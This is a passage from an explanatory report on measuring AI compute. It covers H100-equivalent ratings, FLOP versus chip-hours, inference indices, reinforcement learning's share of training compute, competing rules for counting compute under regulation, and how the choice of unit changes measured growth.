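|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.99 ms | 2.50 ms | 1.19 H100s |
| 44 | 2.99 ms | 2.97 ms | 1.0 H100s |
| 100 | 2.99 ms | 6.76 ms | 0.44 H100s |
| 1,000 | 10.1 ms | 67.6 ms | 0.15 H100s |

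The example leaves out attention, which reads stored information about each user's earlier text. Including it would generally favor the H20, whose strength is memory.

NVIDIA had sold roughly 1.5 million H20s by September 2025, which comes to 220,000 H100e by peak rate. For generating text in small batches, the same chips would match about 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many.

Reading a prompt is closer to the case in the bottom row of the table. KubeDojo's teaching page *GPU Memory Hierarchy and Bandwidth Math for LLM Inference* explains that a chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together but has to write an answer one token at a time. Pretraining also processes many known tokens at once, so 0.15 is about right for pretraining.

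Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model writes answers during training and then learns from them. Suppose H100s would spend half their hours writing in small batches and half learning. An H20 is worth 1.19 H100s for writing and 0.15 for learning, or 0.27 overall. If writing took up 80% of the H100 hours, the H20 would be worth 0.5 overall. A developer with both chips could use the H20s for writing and the H100s for learning, and each H20 would then be worth more than either overall figure.

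### Memory size and connections between chips

The H200 counts as one H100e, but it has 141 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB and can read it at 4.8 TB per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. A model whose weights fill 70 GB leaves 10 GB free for users' conversations on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200, so the H200 could hold about seven times as many conversations of the same length. The difference is much smaller for pretraining, where the extra memory mainly avoids some recomputation and some splitting of the model between chips.

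Large models also depend on the connections between chips. An H100 can send about 450 GB per second to the seven other chips in its server. On the cluster that Patel and Nishball describe, each H100's link to other servers carried 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second. A job that fits within one server doesn't need the slower link, but large training runs use it constantly.

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack to each other at 900 GB per second in each direction. This bandwidth hardly affects the system's H100e. It matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which have to send each token to the chips that hold the right experts.

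H100e also doesn't account for the speed of the links between chips. The H800 counts as one H100e despite its slower links, which are probably part of why DeepSeek-V3's run reached only 17% of the 8-bit peak. Llama 3 405B reached 43% on H100s in Patel and Nishball's benchmark, but it needs less communication because it is not a mixture-of-experts model.

### Training speed across chip generations

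MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality. In June 2025, NVIDIA reported that GB200 NVL72 systems trained Llama 3.1 405B 2.2 times as fast as the same number of Hopper chips. Epoch AI counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100e based on peak 8-bit rates, which overstates the measured speedup by about 15%, a small error for a comparison between two chip generations.

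The error was larger for the next chip because NVIDIA used 4-bit training. In November 2025, it reported that GB300 NVL72 systems were more than four times as fast as Hopper at the same task. The 8-bit ratio, again 2.53, is more than a third below the reported speedup, while the ratio between the chips' fastest formats, 7.6, is almost double it.

Because MLPerf runs must reach a quality target, the 4-bit result already reflects some of the harm that lower precision does to training. But the benchmark covers only a short part of a real training run, and in NVIDIA's own 4-bit experiment the gap in loss relative to higher precision was widest near the end. Real runs might therefore gain somewhat less from 4-bit training.

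Benchmarks also leave out long interruptions. According to Patel and Nishball, no developer had completed a large-scale training run on GB200 NVL72 racks as of August 2025, because the software was immature and the connections inside the racks kept failing. They expected considerable improvement by the end of the year. In August, 100,000 GB200s counted as 253,000 H100e, even though a developer could not yet use them together for the largest training runs.

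An H100-hour can also deliver less training compute at one cloud provider than at another. Patel and Nishball found that one of Google's older H100 services had about 10% lower utilisation than average for training models of around 70 billion parameters, and 15–20% lower for a mixture-of-experts model. They concluded that customers should pay 10–20% less for that service.

Comparing chips from different makers is even harder, because developers adapt a model's design to the hardware they own. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns against expecting a model trained on one chip to run well on another without changes. A benchmark that runs the same model on each chip can therefore favour the chip the model was designed for.

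### Inference and Epoch AI's new index

Peak rates are a much worse guide to inference. NVIDIA reported that a B200 generated more than four times as much text per second as an H200 when running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For DeepSeek-R1, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, it reported a 15-fold gain for the GB200 NVL72 over the H200. The peak 8-bit rates of both new chips are only around 2.3 to 2.5 times the H200's. Some of the gain comes from using 4-bit numbers, which halve the data to be moved and for which the H200 has no fast circuits. The fast connections across the rack probably explain much of the difference between the two results. Both figures come from NVIDIA, which sells the chips, and they compare systems at chosen response speeds, where the H200 may do especially badly.

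The B300 shows a smaller version of the problem. Its peak rate is 1.5 times the B200's in 4-bit but the same in 8-bit. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language benchmark page, lists inference results in which eight B300s produced 70,326 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 and eight B200s produced 58,582, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio was also 1.2 with OpenAI's gpt-oss. With Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, the B300s did 78 units of work per second and the B200s 79. Neither the 8-bit ratio of 1.0 nor the 4-bit ratio of 1.5 is right for all three models. Different companies submitted some of these results, so differences in their software may account for part of the variation.

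*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in November 2026. The index includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Epoch AI built it because inference performance can improve much more than FLOP/s does.

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of Epoch AI's results, explains that the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once for AI agents working through long, multi-step tasks. Each request has a context of 262,000 tokens, already processed and stored, plus about 1,000 new tokens. The stored context takes up a lot of memory, and the chip has to read from it repeatedly as it generates output. The estimate therefore depends on the chip's memory capacity and bandwidth,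 as well as its arithmetic speed, connections and supported low-precision formats.

The gaps between chips change considerably:

| Comparison | By 8-bit peak rate | By the inference index |
|---|---|---|
| One GB300 in H200s | 2.5 | 8 |
| One Vera Rubin VR200 in GB300s | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| One Vera Rubin VR200 in H200s | 8.8 | about 18 |

The step from the GB300 to Rubin is larger than the step from the H200 to the GB300 when measured by peak rates, but smaller when measured by the index. Rubin improves on the GB300 more in 8-bit arithmetic than in overall ability to serve agents.

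The index also changes the estimated share of the world's computing capacity that each type of chip provides. In mid-2026, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips (the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300) had 50% of the peak 8-bit capacity of all AI chips sold, but 73% of the capacity for serving agents. For each unit of peak arithmetic, they could serve about 2.7 times as many agent requests as the average of all other chips. The B300 and GB300 provided about 47% of the total agent capacity, and Google's TPUv7 provided about 14%.

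These figures are calculated from specifications and don't account for how well the software works. When Epoch AI compared the predictions with measured results for Kimi K3, the GB300 ran at about half its predicted speed. If the H200 also fell short by half, the GB300's advantage would still be eightfold. If the H200 reached its predicted speed, the advantage would be only fourfold, still well above the 2.5-fold advantage calculated from peak rates.

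The long context also affects the result. Another benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, replays recorded coding tasks with contexts that average about 27,000 tokens, a tenth of the length in Epoch AI's index. NVIDIA reported that GB300 systems ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s on that test. A GB300 uses more power than an H200, so the best-case advantage per chip would be even higher. Because these results differ so much, an inference ratio needs a description of the workload it applies to.

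### Chips with different designs

Some researchers go further and argue that no single FLOP/s figure can cover the new kinds of AI chip. Groq, for example, builds memory into the processor itself instead of attaching separate memory chips. Its design can move 150 TB of data per second, about 19 times as much as a B200. Peak FLOP/s would not reflect most of that advantage, and a worldwide total of memory bandwidth that counts only separate memory chips would leave Groq out entirely. However, memory inside a processor takes up a lot of space and is expensive, so a large model needs a great many of these chips.

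They also argue that an operation can mean different things. FuriosaAI's chip works with tensor contractions, a more general form of matrix multiplication that can reuse each piece of data more often. This part of the argument is weaker, because a tensor contraction still consists of multiplications and additions, which a FLOP count can include in the usual way. Reusing data more often affects how close the chip gets to its peak, so it belongs in the utilisation figure.

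Their proposed alternative is to model each type of chip separately, including what limits its speed and how quickly engineers are removing those limits. That would probably give better forecasts, but it would not give a total for a company that owns several types of chip, which is mainly what a common unit is for.

Epoch AI accepts that real performance can differ from the specifications but considers operations per second the most useful single measure, because AI chips exist to perform operations. The measured results support this fairly well for training, where the 8-bit ratio was about 15% too high for the GB200, but much less well for inference, for which Epoch AI now publishes a separate index. Chips that depart from the GPU design could make the measure less useful for training too, but even the researchers who raise this objection expect GPU-like chips to remain dominant until about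 2028.

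## Which computations to include in the total

The Allen Institute for AI used 1.49 million GPU-hours for the final training runs of its Olmo 3 language models. Including earlier experiments and failed runs raises the total to 8.34 million, as Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. Also including the time spent generating training data raises it to about 13.2 million, but this total combines hours on AMD chips with hours on H100s. The largest of these GPU-hour totals is nearly nine times the smallest, although all three are for the same models.

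A total's scope is the set of computations it includes. Two totals in the same unit are comparable only if they have the same scope. Scope used to matter less because, according to Epoch AI, pre-training (learning to predict ordinary text) made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now do much more computation outside pre-training, and FLOP and chip-hours differ most for reinforcement learning.

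### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from its own attempts at a task:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, such as a maths question.
2. A program or another model grades them.
3. The training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

The updated model then generates new attempts, and the loop repeats. Generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes 6N, so each token takes 8N. Some methods also run every attempt through an older copy of the model, to keep the new one from drifting too far, which brings the total to 10N. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) includes this step and counts an RL token as 5/3 of an ordinary training token.

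Grading can add a lot more compute, and a single FLOP total doesn't separate it from the compute used to update the weights. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained small models on maths problems with fixed FLOP budgets. When a simple program did the grading, the best runs used about 72% of their FLOP to update the weights. That share was about 44% when a separate 7-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning, largely because the grader used part of the budget.

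In some systems, almost all of the compute goes into the attempts. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and it searched through possible continuations before every move. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and that training on that move used about 10^11. Leaving out the self-play would therefore omit more than 99% of the total.

### Why the attempts take so many chip-hours

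Writing the attempts is only a quarter of the 8N for a language model, but it can take most of the time because generating text leaves a chip's arithmetic circuits mostly idle. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote attempts that averaged over 10,000 tokens. The separate chips that updated the weights spent about 75% of their time waiting for attempts.

Morrison and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of utilisation. The larger reasoning model has 32 billion parameters, and it learned from about 18.7 billion tokens in RL:

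8 × (32 × 10^9) × (18.7 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP

This stage took 96,561 H100-hours, including a few for another kind of fine-tuning. The chips therefore achieved about 1.4% of their 16-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, the same arithmetic would have taken about 3,400 H100-hours. The estimate leaves out attention and any attempts the developers discarded before the update step, so the true utilisation was probably somewhat higher.

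Reinforcement learning (RL) took about 8% of the total hours for Olmo's final training. If the earlier stages ran at 40% utilisation, RL was only about 0.3% of the FLOP. Its share of the training therefore depends on whether it is measured in hours or FLOP.

The gap can be even harder to predict when the model uses outside tools. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an agent that learned to do research with a search engine. Training it took about 13 times fewer GPU-hours than training an earlier system, but only 6.8 times fewer attempts. GPU-hours in such a run depend partly on how quickly the search engine responds, which doesn't affect the amount of arithmetic.

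### Plotting results against GPU-hours

The largest published study of how RL scales uses GPU-hours as its measure of compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours on NVIDIA GB200s, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted this curve to the average pass rate, R:

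R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of GPU-hours used so far, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. The model reaches half of its possible gain after C_mid GPU-hours, and B sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

Results measured in GPU-hours depend partly on the quality of the engineering. Khatri and colleagues tested a change that let the chips generating attempts keep working while others updated the weights. The ceiling stayed about the same, but the model approached it sooner, largely because the chips were idle less. A plot against FLOP would not show this time saving. Another change, using more precise numbers in the model's output step, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and a plot in either unit would show that.

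The 100,000-hour run comes to 253,000 H100e-hours by peak speed, but converting it to FLOP requires guessing its utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 5–20% for RL in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Across both ranges, the run could have used between 9 × 10^21 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

It's also unclear how far ahead such curves can predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the ceiling usually appears too late in training for most runs to reach it, and that until then a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits well. Its predictions for maths were reliable up to twice the compute, but those for coding and planning varied more. Khatri and colleagues also predicted up to a doubling, except with a larger mixture-of-experts model, where they went from 16,000 to 45,000 hours.

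### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the base model of DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, an earlier model trained with RL alone, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data, and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total of 147,000 is about 5% of the 2.788 million hours for DeepSeek-V3, or under 2% without R1-Zero. Both percentages exclude the trial runs that DeepSeek did on A100s with a smaller model.

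Outside estimates of RL's share, made before DeepSeek disclosed these hours, were much too high. Epoch AI put R1-Zero's RL at a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, and Erben and colleagues used a similar figure for R1. But even running continuously at the full 8-bit peak, 101,000 H800-hours would come to 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, just over a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24. RL runs far below peak, so the real share must have been much smaller.

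The best measured figure from 2026 is for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues found that RL took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of a total that includes experiments but not data generation. Olmo is small by commercial standards, and the largest developers may well use a bigger share of their compute for RL. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

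Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the coding company Cursor spent more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than was spent on pre-training the base model. If so, RL was more than half of the total for at least one commercial model. The claim would be much stronger if it referred to FLOP rather than chip-hours, because models generate their attempts slowly during RL, which uses more chip-hours per FLOP.

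Research on the best share of compute for RL has produced mixed results. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) used a simplified mathematical model of training and found that the best share first rises with the total budget and then falls. Both studies are far from the scale of commercial training, so they offer little guidance for large developers.

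### Three counting rules

All the main counting rules include pre-training and the weight updates in RL. They disagree about the work that surrounds them.

The Frontier Model Forum has the narrowest rule. It leaves out discarded versions of a model, on the grounds that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. It also leaves out models that the developer trained separately, and accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Its brief does not cover synthetic data (training text written by a model) or the attempts a model makes during RL.

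Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. RL attempts meet the second condition because the current model generates them. Failed runs do not count, and neither does generating synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models.

Distillation is harder to fit into this scheme. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. Erben and colleagues count the compute used to produce those probabilities, but not the compute used to train the teacher. But for a fixed text, the probabilities do not depend on the student, so a developer could save them to train another student. Judged by the two questions alone, the probabilities look more like reusable synthetic data.

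In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose the broadest rule, which counts all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, including failed runs, recomputation, data creation and the training of any teacher model. Their main concern is what they call the distillation loophole, in which a developer trains a teacher with a lot of compute, uses it to produce a student with much less, and reports only the student's compute. They exempt resources that anyone can get for free, but suggest that a developer should still count models it released itself in the previous six months or so.

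They give DeepSeek-V3 as an example of the loophole, because it learned partly from R1 and its widely quoted budget of about $6 million excludes R1. DeepSeek has since published a total of 147,000 GPU-hours for R1, which would cost $294,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumes. Including them would raise the budget by only about 5%, so DeepSeek-V3 is a weak example. The loophole could still be very large for a developer whose teacher model is much bigger than the student.

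The two broader rules also differ on safety work. Casper, Bailey and Schreier exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to avoid it. Erben and colleagues advise against such an exemption because safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are often hard to tell apart.

### One model under each rule

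Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens of text, then on another 4 trillion by distillation from a teacher with 250 billion active parameters. The developer had trained the teacher on 16 trillion tokens, and the teacher wrote 1 trillion of the model's 18 trillion tokens of text. In RL, the model writes and learns from 5 trillion tokens of attempts, which a simple program grades. Two earlier pre-training runs failed, one after 5 trillion tokens and the other after 3 trillion.

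The table below assumes H100s running in 16-bit, at 5% utilisation when a model writes text and 40% for everything else.

| Computation | FLOP | H100-hours | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | *Practical Principles* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.4 × 10^24 | 3.8 million | yes | yes | yes |
| Distillation: student's training | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.8 million | yes | yes | yes |
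| Distillation: teacher's probabilities | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.4 million | no | yes | yes |
| Teacher's own training | 2.4 × 10^25 | 16.9 million | no | no | yes |
| Writing synthetic data | 5 × 10^23 | 2.8 million | not addressed | no | yes |
| RL: writing attempts | 5 × 10^23 | 2.8 million | not addressed | yes | yes |
| RL: updating weights | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 million | yes | yes | yes |
| Two failed runs | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1.7 million | no | no | yes |

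Epoch AI's own database adds up pre-training and post-training (the stages after it, such as RL) and leaves out extras such as synthetic data. Including that method, the totals are:

| Rule | FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, leaving out both kinds of writing | 8.1 × 10^24 | 5.7 million |
| Epoch AI | 8.6 × 10^24 | 8.5 million |
| Frontier Model Forum, including both kinds of writing | 9.1 × 10^24 | 11.3 million |
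| Erben and colleagues | 1.06 × 10^25 | 9.9 million |
| *Practical Principles*, if the teacher were a free open model | 1.35 × 10^25 | 14.4 million |
| *Practical Principles*, with the developer's own teacher | 3.75 × 10^25 | 31.2 million |

The highest total is 4.6 times the lowest, and whether the model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP depends on the rule. Most of the difference comes from the teacher's training. If the developer used the same teacher for three students, the broadest rule would add 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to each student's total, although the developer did that computation only once.

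The gaps in the Frontier Model Forum's brief affect chip-hours much more than FLOP. Including both kinds of writing adds 12% to the FLOP but doubles the chip-hours. The ranking of the rules can also depend on the unit. With the writing included, the forum's rule gives fewer FLOP than Erben and colleagues' rule but more chip-hours.

Erben and colleagues also allow developers to leave small items out of detailed tracking if the items together make up less than 20% of the total. In this example, the teacher's probabilities account for 19% of the total under their rule. If the developer left them out, the count would fall from 1.06 × 10^25 to 8.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. Regulators could still ask the developer to count them, but they would first have to know about the omission.

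Recomputation would widen the spread further. If the developer had repeated every forward pass during training, the broadest total would rise to 4.9 × 10^25. The total for the version with an open teacher would also change, but the others would stay the same.

### Final runs and experiments

Two failed runs are a modest allowance for what developers actually spend on experiments. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models:

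| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs, mostly by converting FLOP to chip-hours and multiplying by a rental price. Their estimates are sensitive to individual models. For example, MiniMax's share would be about 12% without its video models.

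The OpenAI figure depends on press reports and a good deal of guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI spread its research costs over two years, and estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The two low values give 86 million H100-hours, and the two high values give 396 million.

Olmo 3 provides a check based on measured hours instead of money. Excluding data generation, its final runs took 18% of the GPU-hours, which is within the range for the three companies. Experiments and failed runs took 68.5% of the hours for pre-training and more than 91% for each later stage. Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so these shares would probably be smaller in FLOP.

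If final runs are 10–20% of a developer's compute, the other work is four to nine times as large. A rule that includes everything upstream therefore has to specify how to assign each experiment to a model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier accept that some cases will be unclear, such as basic research that later helps several models. Erben and colleagues avoid this assignment by treating discarded experiments as contributions to the field in general. This simplifies the count but leaves out most of the compute the developer used.

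### Whether every operation should count equally

Epoch AI argues that even a complete total would be a poor guide to capability, because some uses of compute improve a model much more than others. It estimates that o1-high's reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have barely changed the test scores. Distillation can be just as efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

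In an even more extreme example from Erben and colleagues, one stage in training Tülu 405B, an open model, taught it to prefer better answers. This stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training. That is too little to notice in the FLOP total, but the stage raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

Nobody knows how to weight each use of compute by how much it improves the model, which would be the obvious remedy. Epoch AI says researchers understand little about how each use contributes to capability or how the uses affect one another. The value of RL, for example, depends on how good the pre-trained model is. Any fixed set of weights would also go out of date as methods changed, and developers would have a reason to label their work as whichever use had the lowest weight.

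An inclusive count avoids arguments over how to classify each job. Chip logs record all the work done on a developer's own hardware, so an inspector can check the total against them. Epoch AI accepts that compute totals are easier to audit and to compare between companies. An inclusive total is probably more useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look than a finer measure that outsiders cannot check.

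But an inclusive count is simple only in chip-hours. In the invented example, the work that Erben and colleagues include took 9.9 million H100-hours. Converting all those hours at 40% utilisation would give 1.41 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a third too high, because the chips ran at only 5% utilisation while the model wrote its RL attempts. An inspector would need separate hours and utilisation for writing the attempts, and so would still have to classify the work. Logs also omit anything that ran on another company's chips, such as a teacher model that the developer paid to use over the internet.

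Developers could avoid much of this dispute by publishing the FLOP for each part as well as the total. Readers could then add up whichever parts they needed. Wilhelm and Kao recommend reporting the FLOP for attempts, updates and grading separately, and Casper, Bailey and Schreier want an itemised report that regulators can audit. Morrison and colleagues have shown with Olmo 3 that the bookkeeping is feasible, though developers may object that such a report would reveal too much about their methods.

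## How the unit changes measured growth

According to Epoch AI (2026), the training compute of frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 when measured in FLOP. The number of chips in a large training run has grown only about 1.7-fold a year. Both figures can be right, but comparing growth rates in different units can lead someone to badly misjudge the trend.

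### Growth rates side by side

The estimates below all come from Epoch AI, including Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the fivefold figure. Some of them started out as doubling times, which convert to yearly growth like this:

growth per year = 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

| Quantity | Unit | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | FLOP | since 2020 | 5 | 4–6 (90%) |
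| Training compute, frontier models of all kinds | FLOP | since 2018 | 4.2 | 3.7–4.6 (80%) |
| Chips in a frontier training run | chips | since 2018 | 1.7 | 1.5–1.9 (80%) |
| Length of a frontier training run | days | since 2018 | 1.5 | 1.4–1.7 (80%) |
| AI chips sold worldwide per quarter | H100e | 2022 to late 2025 | 3.3 | 2.7–4.1 (90%) |
| AI chips sold worldwide per quarter | H100e | 2024 to 2026 | 2.5 | – |
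| Largest AI data centre | H100e | since August 2024 | 3.3 | – |
| Largest AI data centre | watts | since mid-2024 | 2.3 | – |

Some of the variation comes from the period measured rather than the unit. The two rows for chip sales are both in H100e, but the first includes 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. Juniewicz and You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), measured growth from 2024, after that surge. Growth may have slowed further since then, but Bogaart and colleagues say the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

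Measured growth also depends on which models are included. In 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* used about ten times as much data and found a doubling time closer to six months, or fourfold growth a year. OpenAI used petaflop-days and Epoch AI used FLOP, but this difference doesn't affect the growth rates.

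The unit does affect measured growth in the two rows for the largest data centre, where capacity has grown faster in H100e than in watts because newer chips do more operations per watt. Epoch AI found a similar gap for OpenAI, whose data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year.

Counting chips understates growth even more. By Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, the number of AI chips NVIDIA sold fell 3% between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, from about 1.07 million to 1.03 million. Measured in H100e, its sales almost tripled, from 0.83 million to 2.37 million, because most of the chips sold in the later quarter were B200s and B300s.

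### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

To find out why training FLOP has grown, Epoch AI studied 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest at its release. It fitted a separate trend to the number of chips, the length of the run, and the chip's peak speed in the number format used for training. The yearly growth factors were 1.69, 1.53 and 1.41. Multiplying the first two gives the growth in chip-hours:

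1.69 × 1.53 = 2.59

Including chip speed gives the growth in FLOP, if utilisation stays the same:

2.59 × 1.41 = 3.65

These small differences in the yearly rate become large ones within a few years.

| Unit for the same training runs | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.69 | 14-fold |
| Chip-hours | 2.59 | 116-fold |
| FLOP, from the three factors | 3.65 | 640-fold |
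| FLOP, fitted directly | 4.17 | 1,260-fold |

The directly fitted FLOP trend is steeper than the product of the three factors. Epoch AI attributes this to missing data, since a developer may disclose the number of chips but not the length of the run. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but the evidence is weak because only 22 of the models had a utilisation estimate.

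A series in H100e-hours would capture most of the growth that raw chip-hours miss, because it weights each hour by the speed of the chip. It might still rise a little more slowly than FLOP, because H100e rates a chip by its peak speed in a fixed format, whichever format the developer used. A switch from 32-bit to 16-bit training on the same chips would therefore not change their H100e rating, although Epoch AI's decomposition counts it as an increase in chip speed.

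Run length also explains most of the gap between the growth of clusters and the growth of training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so capacity grew about 2.6-fold. Multiplying by 1.53 to account for longer runs gives 3.9-fold growth a year, close to the FLOP trend.

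Training runs can't keep getting longer at this pace. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and it expected frontier models to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If run length stopped growing and the other two trends continued, growth in FLOP would fall from 3.65-fold to 2.4-fold a year. Developers could offset this by adding chips faster.

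### A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training

If a developer trains one model a year on 10,000 H100s for 100 days, each run takes 24 million H100-hours, or 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit at 40% utilisation. Training compute then shows no growth in any unit. The developer later switches to 8-bit. In the H100 benchmarks that Patel and Nishball reported, 8-bit training was 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as 16-bit, so we assume a factor of 1.5.

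The developer can use the extra speed to do more training in the same 100 days, or to train the same model on the same text in 67 days.

| Unit | Last 16-bit run | First 8-bit run, same 100 days | First 8-bit run, same model and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 3.4 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| H100-hours | 24 million | 24 million | 16 million |
| H100e-hours | 24 million | 24 million | 16 million |

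If the run stays at 100 days, measured compute rises by 50% in FLOP and stays the same in H100-hours. If the model and training text stay the same instead, measured compute is unchanged in FLOP and falls by a third in H100-hours. H100e-hours match H100-hours here because an H100 counts as one H100e in either format.

An outsider who knew only the hours and assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak would get both cases wrong. The estimate would be 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the 100-day run, double the previous year's. For the shorter run it would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a rise of a third even though the amount of arithmetic had not changed. But when compute grows fivefold a year, a 1.5-fold jump equals only about three months of growth, so it would hardly alter a long-run trend.

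Changing the number format used to calculate H100e can distort measured growth more. Google trained PaLM (2022) on 6,144 TPU v4 chips, which equal about 1,710 H100e by 16-bit speed but 850 by 8-bit speed, because the TPU v4, unlike the H100, is no faster in 8-bit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B (2024) on up to 16,384 H100s, which is the same number of H100e in either format. Growth from the first cluster to the second is therefore 9.6-fold by 16-bit speed or 19-fold by 8-bit speed. Both companies trained in 16-bit, so 9.6-fold is the better figure for these two runs.

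### Peak speed and the capacity to serve agents

H100e also leaves out improvements in memory and in the connections between chips, which Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index includes. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all AI chips sold up to mid-2026 with those sold up to mid-2025. Their total 8-bit peak speed grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to serve AI agents, as measured by the index, grew 4.6-fold.

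*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the higher figure. The interval reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each type were sold, but the index may be a larger source of error. If all Blackwell chips ran at half their predicted speed, as the GB300 did with Kimi K3, and other chips did not fall short of theirs, growth would be between 2.9-fold and 4.6-fold, depending on how much of the mid-2025 capacity was already Blackwell.

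No single upward correction suits every H100e trend. Rubin's advantage over the GB300 is smaller by the index than by peak speed, so H100e could start to overstate growth once Rubin makes up most sales. There are already signs of a slowdown, as the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 had 3.3 times the agent capacity of those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in the total.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) had earlier estimated slower growth using a different method. It modelled how quickly Blackwell chips could run one large open model, then projected the result forward using trends in the world's arithmetic capacity (3.4-fold a year) and memory bandwidth (4.1-fold a year). Whichever grows more slowly eventually becomes the bottleneck, so projected inference capacity also grows about 3.4-fold a year, for both short and long requests. This estimate and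 Li's 4.6 conflict less than they seem to, because the former is a long-run projection and the latter covers a single year of rapid hardware change.

For training, measured speeds have followed peak speeds more closely, so growth in H100e is probably close to growth in the capacity to train.

### How outsiders estimate undisclosed totals

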